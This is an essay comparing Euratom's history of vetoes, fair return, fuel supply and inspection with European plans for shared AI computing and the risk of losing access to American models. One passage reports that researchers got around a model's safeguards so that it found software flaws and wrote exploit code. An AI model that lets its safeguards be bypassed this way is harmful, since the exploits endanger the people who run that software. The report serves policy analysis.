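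France accused Euratom of wasting money on too many minor projects. It said the Commission had awarded contracts and scattered the research centre's sites to satisfy demands for fair return, and that as a result even the centre's own laboratories did not coordinate their work. It also wanted Euratom to resist American manufacturers more strongly.

West Germany agreed that there were too many projects. But it disliked French state control and wanted a freer market.

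Belgium also supported the French complaint about scattered projects. The three governments proposed a much shorter programme that concentrated on reactors of the Orgel type, fast reactors and fusion.

Italy, the Netherlands and Luxembourg still wanted to build power stations quickly, using American reactors. Guzzetti also includes Belgium in this group, which is possible, since a government can want both fewer research projects and more power stations. France could not accept American reactors, so the two proposals had little in common.

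The ministers granted 5.5 million, about a ninth of what the Commission had asked for. They also moved 34.8 million from other projects to Ispra, for work on Orgel, fast reactors and fusion. The agreement therefore gave Italy a fair return, and France signed it despite its earlier complaints about fair return. France could hardly have prevented this, because changing the programme required Italy's vote too.

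From then on the governments approved Euratom's spending month by month, which ruled out new projects. A laboratory funded this way can pay salaries and electricity bills, but it can't sensibly order a machine that takes two years to build.

### How every government got a veto

Research programmes had always needed a unanimous vote, and France wanted the same rule for every other decision. The other five member states had already failed to keep Hirsch as president against de Gaulle's wishes.

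In July 1965, weeks after the quarrel over Euratom's budget, France began boycotting the Council of the common market in a dispute over farm spending and majority voting. The boycott ended with the Luxembourg compromise of January 1966. France insisted that when a member's very important interests were at stake, ministers must keep talking until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this as a rule, but in practice every government now had a veto.

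The veto harmed Euratom mainly because research programmes were limited to five years. A government could block the next programme by refusing to agree to it, whereas removing the inspectors would have required changing the treaty. After 1967, disagreement alone left Euratom on interim budgets.

In November 1968 Robert Galley, the French research minister, listed the work that France would still support. According to Gérard, the list included Orgel, fusion, nuclear measurement, biology and most of Euratom's other main projects, but Galley said this work needed only 35 to 40 per cent of the research centres' staff. He also wanted to exclude Ispra from work on fast reactors and leave it all to Cadarache and Karlsruhe. France, which had been criticising fair return for three years, was defending its own site at Cadarache.

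The ministers reached a compromise on the night of 20 December. They gave the joint programme and the supplementary one without France 120 million francs each for 1969. By Gérard's figures, the total was just over half of Euratom's average annual spending under the second programme. The ministers gave themselves until 1 July 1969 to agree on a proper multiannual programme, and missed the deadline by more than three and a half years.

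The supplementary programmes let each government choose what to pay for. A separate nuclear agency, under the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, had worked this way since the late 1950s. The Dutch and German governments jointly ran the high-flux reactor at Petten through a supplementary programme. Letting governments opt in removed much of the reason for a veto, because France no longer had to block a project to avoid paying for it. It also removed the cross-subsidy, since no government had to fund work that mainly benefited its partners. Euratom's joint work could therefore shrink to the projects all six governments wanted.

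Majority voting might not have given the Euratom Commission what it wanted. The three governments that asked for a shorter programme in 1965 together paid 69.9 per cent of the budget. If votes had been weighted by contribution, they would have won, and Ispra might have lost some of its work. Italy would then have paid 23 per cent of the cost of a programme it had opposed. That would probably still have been better than the five years of interim budgets from 1968 to 1972, because scientists would have known which projects would continue.

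### Orgel, the reactor that nobody opposed

Orgel was the kind of project that six governments with vetoes could agree on, because no member was working on a reactor of its type. It also gave Ispra work, which pleased Italy. J. C. Leny, who described the project in Euratom's bulletin in 1962, knew that some people thought it unwise to concentrate on one project. He thought a collection of small projects, however promising, would be worse because it would have no common purpose.

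Leny's reasoning was sound, but Orgel had too little money. Guéron, Euratom's research director, estimated that taking a completely new reactor from the first experiments to a working power station would cost at least 400 million units of account. Orgel had 57 million. Most of Ispra's laboratories also worked on it, so it is reasonable to count much of Ispra's 75 million, but even the two budgets combined come to only a third of Guéron's figure.

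Ispra planned to build Orgel in three steps. A small experiment called ECO would measure whether the core produced enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. Essor, a larger reactor, would then test the technology, and a prototype power station would follow by about 1970. The United States was interested in organic coolants and might have become a partner, but France blocked an agreement because it did not want Europe to give away its lead in heavy-water technology to American competitors.

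When Ispra presented Orgel to manufacturers in 1965, it could not show that the reactor would be cheaper than those they had already invested in, because Orgel's test reactor, Essor, did not start up until 1967. The Council gave up the project in June 1969, only seven months after France had put it on its list of work worth keeping. Euratom had handed Essor over to the Italian state as soon as it was running, so Italy's fair return was a test reactor for a design that had been abandoned.

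The veto probably explains part of this, because it favoured projects in which no member's manufacturers had a stake. But Orgel might have failed under any voting rule. France's gas-graphite reactor also lost to American light-water reactors, even though a national agency and a state electricity company backed it. The Canadian heavy-water reactor, CANDU, reached the market, which suggests that a reactor like Orgel could survive if it had a customer at home.

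### Where Europe is putting its AI computers

Europe's public AI computers are already more scattered than Euratom's laboratories were. The EU and other European countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). It oversees 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres that also help start-ups use AI, and 13 smaller "antennas" linked to them, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). In April, EuroHPC JU (2026) offered €25 million for a project to coordinate them. The Centre for Future Generations thinks the AI factories are useful to start-ups and universities but too small and spread out for frontier AI, and objects that they have no research strategy.

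The planned gigafactories would be much larger. *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), from the digital policy think tank Open Future, lists four sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000. EuroHPC JU expects to place them in at least seven member states. Most of the 18 states backing the plan will not get one unless many of the sites cross borders.

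The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets the rules for choosing among bids. Independent experts evaluate the bids on technical quality, finances and the likely effect on European AI, and EuroHPC's Governing Board makes the decision. The EU has half of the Board's votes. A decision needs its support plus that of at least 55 per cent of the participating member states, representing at least 65 per cent of their combined population. No government can therefore block the choice alone, whereas Luxembourg could have stopped any of Euratom's research programmes while paying 0.2 per cent of the cost. In answers published before the call, EuroHPC JU wrote that member states would have no role in evaluation and selection. That is hard to reconcile with their votes on the Board, but it may only mean that governments must stay out of the scoring.

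The EU pays up to 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match this. Private consortia finance the rest. For the current call, the public side pays by promising in advance to buy computing time, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). A state has to pay only for a site the Board chooses on its own territory. A state without one can still buy time at a site elsewhere. The EU and the states each receive computing time in proportion to what they pay.

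These rules amount to a fair return for every state that pays. They resemble the supplementary programmes of 1969, except that opting in is now the normal arrangement instead of a way out of a crisis. Italian money goes only to Italian sites unless Italy chooses otherwise, so Italy can't complain that its money went to a German site. As a result, national money is hardly pooled. The pooled part is the EU's own contribution, up to €5 billion of the planned €30 billion.

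Only about €1 billion of this is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. A government that loses the contest for a site could therefore still veto that budget, though it would risk much else in the same negotiation. National budgets have already caused a delay. In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for one of the two groups of bids to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit funds. EuroHPC wants each site to start within 18 months of its selection, so the first will probably not open before the second half of 2028.

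Once a site exists, states vote on its public oversight in proportion to the money they have promised for it, and a decision needs 75 per cent of all votes. If the EU keeps its half of the votes, a host that has provided all the national money will hold the other half. Each can then block the other, though the host's veto covers only its own site.

### What splitting the computers would cost

The Centre for Future Generations' "CERN for AI" would have a single "talent hub" and at most five computing campuses. The Centre expected governments to spread the computers over all the participating countries, and argued against doing so. Its technical reason is that chips training a model together must exchange results at high speed, which long distances prevent.

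During training, each group of chips works through different data. After every step, the groups combine their results, which consist of a small correction for each of the model's parameters, and only then can they start the next step. Suppose two sites are training a model of 400 billion parameters, the size planned for EUROPA, and each correction takes up two bytes. Each site has to send the other 800 gigabytes. With a connection of one terabit per second this takes 6.4 seconds, and if the calculation itself takes ten seconds, the chips are idle for 39 per cent of the time. (The speeds are invented, to show how the cost arises.)

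If the sites exchange results only after every 50 steps, the idle time falls to just over 1 per cent. But the two copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so each step improves the model somewhat less. Faster connections also help. Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model in several data centres, over its own network.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's website for AI policy, is more hopeful about sharing out the work. It proposes a few core facilities and cites a collaboration between GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, and the University of Bristol. They are studying how national computing centres could train a model together while each keeps control of its own data. This could reassure governments that worry about sending data abroad. But the article doesn't answer the Centre's objection,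 because it offers no evidence that the method can train a frontier model as quickly as a single site can.

Distance matters less if every site can train a complete model. Each of the Centre's five campuses would have 40,000 Nvidia "superchips", or 80,000 AI chips, and a gigafactory would be about as large. But the Centre chose this size in 2024 to match the models that leading companies were then developing. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading cluster of 2028 to cost about $20 billion, while the Commission has estimated at least €4 billion to €5 billion for a gigafactory. Each gigafactory would therefore be about a quarter of the size of the leading cluster. The €30 billion planned for all seven would have paid for one that matched it.

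In this respect, splitting the computers could harm Europe more than splitting the laboratories harmed Euratom, which never had a project that needed all four sites at once. However, about two-thirds of the €30 billion to be split seven ways is private money that the EU hopes to attract from investors who want to sell computing time to many customers. They would be much less likely to pay for one enormous machine for a public laboratory.

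How EuroHPC divides up the computing time also matters. Suppose that the EU's 17 per cent of the cost buys 17 per cent of the time at a site with 100,000 chips, and that a joint laboratory gets all of it. The laboratory could have 17,000 chips all year, or all 100,000 for 62 days. Either way, it would get about 150 million chip-hours, 50 per cent more than the seven founding states have promised EFAI each year.

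The regulation lets EuroHPC give some of the EU's computing time, free of charge, to projects that develop open frontier models, and lets states add some of theirs. But start-ups and universities also have a claim on that time, and an operator with paying customers will be reluctant to clear the machine of other work for two months.

AI researchers, however, can use a computer from anywhere. Euratom's scientists had to live near their reactors, whereas the Centre notes that American AI researchers mostly work in California and use data centres in places such as Arizona. The Centre's plan allows for 3,000 staff, about a fifth more than Euratom planned to have at its four sites in 1967. The Centre wants them in one place because top researchers are scarce and learn from one another.

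Euratom's history offers only limited support for this. Fusion research lasted even though it was spread over national laboratories in several countries, while Orgel failed even though it was concentrated at Ispra. Having to keep its own sites going probably harmed Euratom more than the number of sites did. In 1965 ministers found work for Ispra by taking money from other projects, whereas the fusion laboratories belonged to national governments and did not depend on Euratom to stay open.

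A few computing campuses could therefore give several governments a return fairly cheaply. Campuses need land and electricity more than they need scientists, so five countries could each host one while the researchers stayed together. Chips become obsolete within several years, so a host would have less to defend than Italy had at Ispra, unless it expected the chips to be replaced.

Agreeing on the talent hub would be much harder. The Centre budgets an average of €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 staff, nearly all of whom would presumably live in or around one city. It offers the other members open research, datasets, remote access to the models and a share of the benefits. France made a similar offer in the 1960s, when it told the smaller members to expect knowledge and not contracts, and they were not satisfied. The offer is better for AI, because a company in Lisbon can use a model trained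 in Paris as soon as it is finished, without first building a reactor industry. But Portugal would still be paying for salaries that its own researchers could earn only by moving away.

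## Cheap oil, American reactors and American AI

A member that was unhappy with Euratom could often buy what it needed abroad. Oil became cheaper in the years after Euratom opened, American companies sold reactors, and the American government sold the fuel for them. These goods were part of each member's outside option, or what it could get without the pool. While they were cheap and plentiful, a minister lost little by blocking a joint programme. In the 1970s the American supply became less reliable, and European governments went back to building plants together, though mostly outside Euratom.

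### Oil after Suez

The Suez Canal reopened in April 1957, a month before Armand and colleagues proposed their target of 15 million kilowatts. They expected the Six to pay ever more for imported fuel, but the price fell. Oil companies had found more oil in the Middle East than they could sell, and new fields in Algeria and Libya added to the surplus. Shipowners had ordered bigger tankers, which made transport cheaper. In February 1959 the companies cut the official price of Saudi crude from $2.08 a barrel to $1.90. A month later the United States put quotas on foreign oil to protect its own producers, which left more of it for Europe. The official price fell again in August 1960, to about $1.80, and large customers paid less.

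A barrel of oil gives about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a power station of the time turned roughly a third of it into electricity, so each dollar off the delivered price of a barrel cut the cost of electricity from oil by about 1.8 mills per kilowatt-hour. Armand and colleagues had estimated the cost of nuclear electricity at 11 to 14 mills and of electricity from imported fuel at 11 to 12, a gap of about one mill between the midpoints. The official price cuts alone would have widened the gap to one and a half mills, and discounts and cheaper shipping widened it further.

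Most of the cost of nuclear electricity goes into building the station, so a company that ordered one in 1958 fixed most of its costs for twenty years or more, whereas the owner of an oil-fired station gained whenever oil got cheaper. Guzzetti finds it paradoxical that the Suez crisis persuaded governments to plan a large nuclear programme and also delayed their realisation that oil would be plentiful. Britain made the same mistake of planning a large nuclear programme before realising that oil would be plentiful.

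The Six also had a coal surplus from 1958, and governments with miners to protect did not want another competitor for coal. Nobody could weigh the fuels against one another for the Six as a whole, because the Coal and Steel Community dealt with coal, the common market with oil and Euratom with nuclear power. The Euratom Commission could not tax oil or ask anyone else to.

Cheap oil hurt the French and British nuclear programmes too, but those governments also wanted plutonium and independence, so they kept funding the programmes when electricity alone did not justify it. Euratom could not offer its members a bomb, and security of supply seemed less urgent once the Suez Canal reopened.

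Between October 1973 and January 1974 the oil producers roughly quadrupled their price, and the case for nuclear power that Armand and colleagues had made in 1957 became a good one. In March 1974 the French government decided to order 13 large reactors within two years, which Framatome built under an American licence. Euratom contributed mainly by lending money for some of the new power stations, from 1977. Expensive oil had made governments want nuclear power again, but by then the larger countries had their own companies that could build reactors.

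### The enrichment plant that the Six did not build

The Six had dropped their plan for a common enrichment plant because American enriched uranium was cheap. The United States had built three enormous enrichment plants for its weapons programme, so it could sell fuel to civil customers without charging them the full cost of starting an industry. A European plant would have had to recover its whole cost from a handful of reactors.

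For the Six, buying European fuel would have been like buying insurance against an American cutoff. If a year's fuel cost P from the United States, it would have cost between 2P and 3P from Europe, so the premium would have been between P and 2P a year. Leaving aside prestige and bombs, that premium was worth paying only if it was less than q × L, where q is the chance that the Americans would stop supplying fuel in a given year and L is the damage if they did.

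In 1956 L was close to zero. Supporters of the American offer asked why Europe should spend large sums on fuel for power stations it did not yet have, and on these numbers they were right. But L grew with every light-water reactor a European company ordered, and cheap American fuel was one of the reasons for ordering them. The offer therefore made Europe more vulnerable to the supplier over time, and ministers were never forced to reconsider it.

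Without the plant, Euratom also lacked the one facility that would have forced the Six to agree on prices, customers and expansion. Guzzetti notes that until 1978 Euratom hardly used the Joint Undertaking, the treaty's legal form for such plants, except to take part in a few national projects. Meanwhile, France had built its own plant at Pierrelatte.

The lost plant's importance is easy to overrate, though. If it had opened in the mid-1960s, it would have had few customers, and the ministers who quarrelled over 50 million units of account in 1965 would have had a much larger annual loss to share out. A plant that every member needed might have held the pool together, but one that lost money for ten years would probably have been abandoned, as Orgel was.

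### The agreement of November 1958

The Euratom Commission and the United States agreed to bring roughly one million kilowatts of nuclear capacity into operation by the end of 1963, with two more years for two of the reactors. The stations were to use reactor types that the Americans had already developed to an advanced stage. They also planned a ten-year research programme, with each side contributing $50 million for the first five years. Euratom's share was equal to almost a quarter of the budget of its whole first programme.

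The American terms were generous. Under a law that Congress passed in August 1958, the United States could:

- sell or lease 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to Euratom, enough to run a million kilowatts for some twenty years;
- guarantee the cost and working life of the fuel, at a risk to itself of up to $90 million;
- buy back up to 4,100 kilograms of the plutonium that the reactors made, for peaceful use only.

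A separate American loan of up to $135 million would help build the stations. A European electricity company that bought an American reactor had a fuel supply, a limit on its fuel costs and a buyer for its by-product, which no European manufacturer could match. The same law told the American Atomic Energy Commission to encourage a strong and competitive equipment industry in the United States.

It produced only three stations: Garigliano in Italy, Gundremmingen in Bavaria and Chooz in the French Ardennes. Each had a capacity of less than 300 megawatts, so together they would have fallen short of 1,000 megawatts even if they had been finished on time. Garigliano first sent power to the grid in January 1964, Gundremmingen at the end of 1966 and Chooz in 1967. The two sides had promised nuclear power at close to the cost of conventional power in Europe, and cheap oil kept lowering that cost.

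The research went mainly into improving American-type reactors and making their fuel cheaper. Euratom paid half the cost of this work while its Ispra centre was developing Orgel, a reactor that would have to compete with the American ones. European firms learned from the work, but most of the benefit went to West German companies that already had American licences.

American support did strengthen one part of the pool, Euratom's inspectorate. The United States dealt with the Six as a single customer and let Euratom's inspectors check the uranium it sold, which gave them work that no member could easily take away. It chose to deal with the Six together because in the 1950s it wanted Western Europe to unite.

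### The Supply Agency

The treaty's drafters expected nuclear fuel to be scarce, and feared that a member with mines or good connections would get it while the others went without. They therefore created the Euratom Supply Agency, which opened in 1960 and was supposed to treat all users equally. It has first claim on uranium and other nuclear fuel produced in the Community, and only it may sign supply contracts, whether the fuel comes from inside or outside the Community.

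The expected uranium shortage never came. By 1960 the American and British militaries had most of the uranium they wanted, and mining companies were looking for customers. Buyers could choose among several sellers, so they gained nothing from going through the Agency in Brussels. The American government set the price of enriched uranium, which left the Agency nothing to bargain over. The Agency soon let buyers and sellers negotiate directly and send it the finished contract to sign.

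France went further and left the Agency out of some contracts. It had its own mines and a military programme, and probably did not want its partners to know where its uranium came from or where it went. The French government also argued that the supply rules had lapsed. Article 76 required the Council to confirm or replace them seven years after the treaty took effect, at the start of 1965, and the ministers did neither.

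The Commission took France to the Court of Justice, which ruled against France on 14 December 1971 in Case 7/71, *Commission v France*. The judges reasoned that the treaty could not have been meant to leave the Community without supply rules, so the old ones applied until the Council agreed on new ones. They added that states had given the Community lasting powers and could take them back only where the treaty expressly allowed it.

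The Council has never replaced the rules, so deadlock among ministers kept the Agency alive. Deadlock had ended the research programme, which lapsed unless every government renewed it. The drafters of an AI pool's founding agreement will have to decide what happens to each function when members cannot agree, and that decision may matter more than the voting rule.

The Agency, now in Luxembourg, must still sign supply contracts for them to be valid in the EU. It mostly watches the market, advises power companies to spread their purchases and helps to secure material for medical isotopes. It has also used its power over contracts to limit dependence on one seller. In 1994 it approved a German power company's contract only on condition that the uranium did not come from the former Soviet Union, and the European courts upheld the decision. In May 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion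 of Ukraine, the European Commission announced that it would propose restricting new contracts for Russian nuclear fuel, which also need the Agency's signature. The members ignored this power while fuel was plentiful and all sellers seemed equally safe, but it became useful when a supplier turned into a political risk.

### When the Americans stopped taking orders

By the early 1970s European companies were ordering light-water reactors in large numbers, and nearly all the enriched uranium for them came from the three American plants. In 1973 the American Atomic Energy Commission began requiring customers to order fixed quantities about eight years before the first delivery. In mid-1974 it stopped signing new contracts because it had sold all its capacity.

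Europe's two enrichment projects began before the American order book closed, so the closure doesn't fully explain why Europe built its own plants. West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands signed the treaty behind Urenco in March 1970, and France and its partners founded Eurodif in 1973. Guzzetti connects the revived idea of a European plant with new centrifuge techniques for enriching uranium, which made such a plant more attractive. The American limits then brought the two projects customers, since companies that could not get a place in the American queue had a strong reason to sign with a European plant. Some European companies also bought enrichment from the Soviet Union, which had begun to sell it in the West.

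A second, political shock came in March 1978, when Congress passed a non-proliferation law that required the United States to renegotiate its agreement with Euratom and get more say over what Europeans did with American fuel. The Community hesitated to negotiate, partly because France objected, and American deliveries stopped for several months until it agreed. The law let deliveries continue for two years during the talks, and after that only if the president renewed the permission. Presidents renewed it every year until 1995, when the two sides settled on a new agreement.

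An unreliable supplier therefore led European states to cooperate, but through two rival enrichment companies, each with its own technology, and the Euratom institutions had little influence on either. This cooperation also came some seventeen years after the Six had dropped the common plant, when there were enough reactors to use the output of two plants.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order that let developers submit their most advanced models for government vetting before release. Participation was voluntary, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

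On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two of its models, whether inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

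The reason was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models it tested found the same flaws, and that every one it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and the Commerce Department did not immediately answer AP's questions. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

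European politicians responded within days. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "not a security risk" and that the episode showed why it needed technological sovereignty (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, sought a way for "trusted partners" to get the newest models (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). Von der Leyen told the same meeting that Europeans' use of the best models was in both sides' interest (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*).

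On 26 June the government restored Mythos to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and promised officials more access to its models before release. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the company withdrew it. At the end of June Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its other partners, including foreign ones, could use Mythos. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

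The direct damage in Europe was probably small, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and companies could keep using older models or switch to a competitor's. In the insurance formula, the episode raised Europeans' estimate of q, the chance of a cut-off, but gave little evidence that L, the loss from one, is large.

### Storing uranium and storing a model

A cut-off works differently for a model than for a reactor, and open-weight models add a third case.

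| | Enriched uranium | American model used over the internet | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer holds | Fuel, often enough for a year or more | An account | A copy of the model |
| What happens when supply stops | The reactor runs until it needs new fuel | Access can end the same day | The copy goes on working, but no newer version arrives |
| How fast the buyer can switch | Years, if every plant has sold its capacity | Days or weeks, if another company's model will do | Days or weeks |
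| Who can stop supply | The exporting government | The developer or its government | Nobody, for existing copies |

Users can lose access to a hosted model faster than a power company can lose its fuel supply. They can also replace it faster, but only while there are competing models that the same control doesn't cover. An order covering all American developers would have left Europeans with Mistral, a few smaller firms and Chinese models.

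Open models are the closest thing AI has to a fuel reserve. One of the models that could reproduce the exploit in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes model weights. A European bank that keeps such a model on its own computers can go on using it without permission from Washington or Beijing. The bank pays only to run the model, because the developer has already paid to train it, much as the American weapons programme had already paid for the enrichment plants.

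Free models are therefore a cheaper alternative than American uranium was, and they weaken the case for a joint laboratory more. But stored models become outdated. If the best open models are three to six months behind the closed ones, the range given by Abecassis and colleagues, a short cut-off sets a user back by about that much. The effect of a two-year cut-off would depend on whether developers were still publishing new models. Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so a European government that relies on them has exchanged one foreign supplier for another, although the Chinese companies cannot take back models that users have already downloaded.

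### What the insurance would cost

The joint laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations proposes would cost almost €12 billion a year. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a serious cut-off (an invented figure, used only to show the scale). Purely as insurance, the laboratory would be worth its cost if a cut-off did at least €120 billion of damage, around 0.7 per cent of the EU's annual output. Losing Fable for three weeks did far less damage than that. Losing every leading American model for a year might do that much if hospitals, banks and software firms had come to depend on them.

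Other benefits from the laboratory, such as licence income or new companies, would reduce the premium. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory's model could take over on the day of the cut-off, which is a strong assumption for a pool with a small fraction of American computing power. EFAI, at around €300 million a year, would pay for itself by preventing a loss of only €3 billion, but nobody expects it to replace a frontier model on that budget.

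L will probably grow as Europeans use more AI, just as it grew when they ordered light-water reactors. If governments wait until the possible loss is large enough to justify the premium, the laboratory will not be ready when they need it. Almost two decades passed between the Six's decision on the enrichment plant and the point when the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders. A country that makes its public services dependent on AI within five years will have much less time to change its mind.

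### Washington's offer

The United States offered Europe an AI partnership while Fable was still offline. On 25 June American media reported that Washington had sent the EU a draft declaration. *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*, a Chinese article by 李 on that report, describes a single page about regulation that favours innovation, joint research and exports of AI technology, and investment. Some member states, which the report did not name, worried that the partnership would become a channel for promoting American AI. The draft is separate from Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI, which France had hesitated over longest among the larger countries.

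The draft was hardly specific to Europe, since Japan's foreign ministry has posted a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* with almost the same sentence about critical minerals, energy and semiconductors. A standard text is a weak basis for guaranteed access to models, and nothing in the reported draft would have prevented another order like the one of 12 June.

The EU nonetheless moved closer to its supplier. On the same 25 June, thirteen days after the cut-off, the European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that it had joined the initiative for the whole Union. Sweden and Finland had signed earlier, and 李 reports that the Commission wanted a common signature to keep Europe from splitting up. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable" to its signatories' economic security. Only weeks before, the Commission had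 proposed laws to reduce reliance on foreign technology. One of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, is meant to ensure that no supplier has a "kill switch" for sensitive public computing.

In November the Americans tried to widen Pax Silica into a pact on economic security. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and to the risk to their freedom to regulate. The United States and nine other countries, none of them in the EU, signed on 15 November. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) adds that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to follow that week, and that the text creates no binding export controls. In July, Giambertoni's *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (2026), a study for the research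 organisation RAND, had concluded that the existing transatlantic institutions had produced no strategic AI partnership. The November text does not seem to change that.

### Bargaining for access or building a substitute

Anton Leicht, who studies what AI means for countries outside the United States and China, has argued that most of them cannot build competitive frontier models and should offer the Americans things they need in exchange for access. By contrast, Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who helped start the EuroStack campaign for European digital infrastructure, thinks that buying American technology deepens Europe's dependence and wants public buyers to buy from European suppliers.

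Euratom's experience supports part of each view. For about fifteen years, the Six saved money by buying American fuel, and the United States delivered it. A government that had insisted on the common plant in 1957 would have paid two or three times as much to guard against a supply problem that did not arise until the 1970s. This favours Leicht. But when the problem came, the Europeans had little power as buyers, because the Americans had more customers than they could serve. The Europeans could negotiate calmly in the 1980s because Urenco and Eurodif were selling fuel, which is closer to Caffarra's argument.

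Europe has more to bargain with in AI than it had in nuclear power. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and no country, including the United States, can do without them. But the Dutch government licenses their export, so one member state controls Europe's strongest bargaining tool. Using it for all 27 would mean risking Dutch jobs and Dutch relations with Washington to get French or Polish companies access to an AI model. The Netherlands may well do that, but it would want something in exchange, and the quarrel over fair return would start again.

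A joint laboratory would not remove the dependence either. EFAI's computers will run mostly on American chips, and AMD is one of its founding partners. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that limited sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world but exempted a small group of allies, including ten of the EU's 27 members. Five of EFAI's seven founders were exempt, but Poland and Luxembourg were not. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it.

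Washington treated the Six as one customer in 1958, but its 2025 rule would have treated some EU members differently from others. Unequal treatment gives the favoured members a reason to keep quiet and the others a reason to make their own arrangements. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) records that France and Germany announced their own partnership on 17 July 2026. This two-country partnership is one of the few early signs that the June cut-off may have brought European governments closer together.

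## Shared inspection

Euratom's inspectors kept working while ministers fought over reactors and budgets, because stopping them would have meant changing the treaty and because inspection took no business away from national manufacturers. This explains why inspection survived the 1960s, but anyone who wants to copy it for AI also needs to know why six governments had agreed to it and why the United States trusted it.

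### How the accounts work

Article 78 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* requires anyone in the Community who runs a plant that makes, separates or uses nuclear material to declare the plant's basic technical characteristics to the Commission. Inspectors need to know where material enters the plant, where it can sit and where it leaves.

The operator then keeps accounts of its nuclear material. Under the regulation in force in 1990, a plant had to record every batch that arrived, left or changed, with its composition, date, sender and recipient, so that anyone could work out how much should be on the site. Carriers could accept or hand over material only against a signed receipt. Exporters had to notify the Commission of larger shipments at least eight working days before preparing them.

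Plant staff periodically measure all the nuclear material they hold. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 tonnes of uranium, receives 300 and ships 310. Its books then show 190 tonnes. If the staff find only 189.8 tonnes, then 0.2 tonnes are unaccounted for. The gap is almost never zero, because dust settles in pipes and scales are imperfect, so inspectors have to judge whether these ordinary causes can explain it.

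This method gets weaker as plants get bigger. The IAEA, the global nuclear inspectorate, counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent, it could lose 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, without inspectors being able to prove it from the accounts. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

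The Commission recruits the inspectors, who can enter any relevant place, see any relevant data and question anyone who works with the material. The host government may send an escort, who must not slow them down. If an operator refuses entry and there is no time to go to the Court of Justice, the Commission can order the inspection itself and get the Court president's approval afterwards.

When companies break the rules, the Commission can, in rising order of severity, warn them, withdraw financial or technical help, put them under outside administrators for up to four months, or take away their nuclear material. It has much less power over governments. It can set a government a deadline for ending a breach and then take the case to the Court, and any other member state concerned may also go to the Court. When Hirsch confronted de Gaulle over access to French sites in 1961, he could not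 use any of the sanctions that apply to companies.

*Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, a paper on the Commission's practice, says that nobody has detected a major diversion since 1958 and credits these powers. The record is good for plants but weaker for transport. In 1968 a ship left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate. The uranium never arrived, and most accounts say it went to Israel.

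### The pallet at Lingen

On 8 May 1990 workers at Advanced Nuclear Fuels, an American-owned fuel plant at Lingen in north-west Germany, moved a pallet out of the store to remove one box of uranium pellets. Someone then left the pallet outdoors near the empty containers and forgot it. It still held three boxes containing 147 kilograms of enriched uranium. Three days later another employee was loading 72 empty containers on to a lorry. He saw the radioactivity labels on the pallet's containers, assumed these containers were empty too, and replaced the labels with ones marking them as empty.

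The lorry drove to Luxembourg airport, and the uranium flew to Seattle as ordinary freight. Staff at the parent company in Richland, Washington, found it on 15 May during a routine radiation check. Staff at Lingen told the Commission the next day. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) records these facts, which the company did not dispute.

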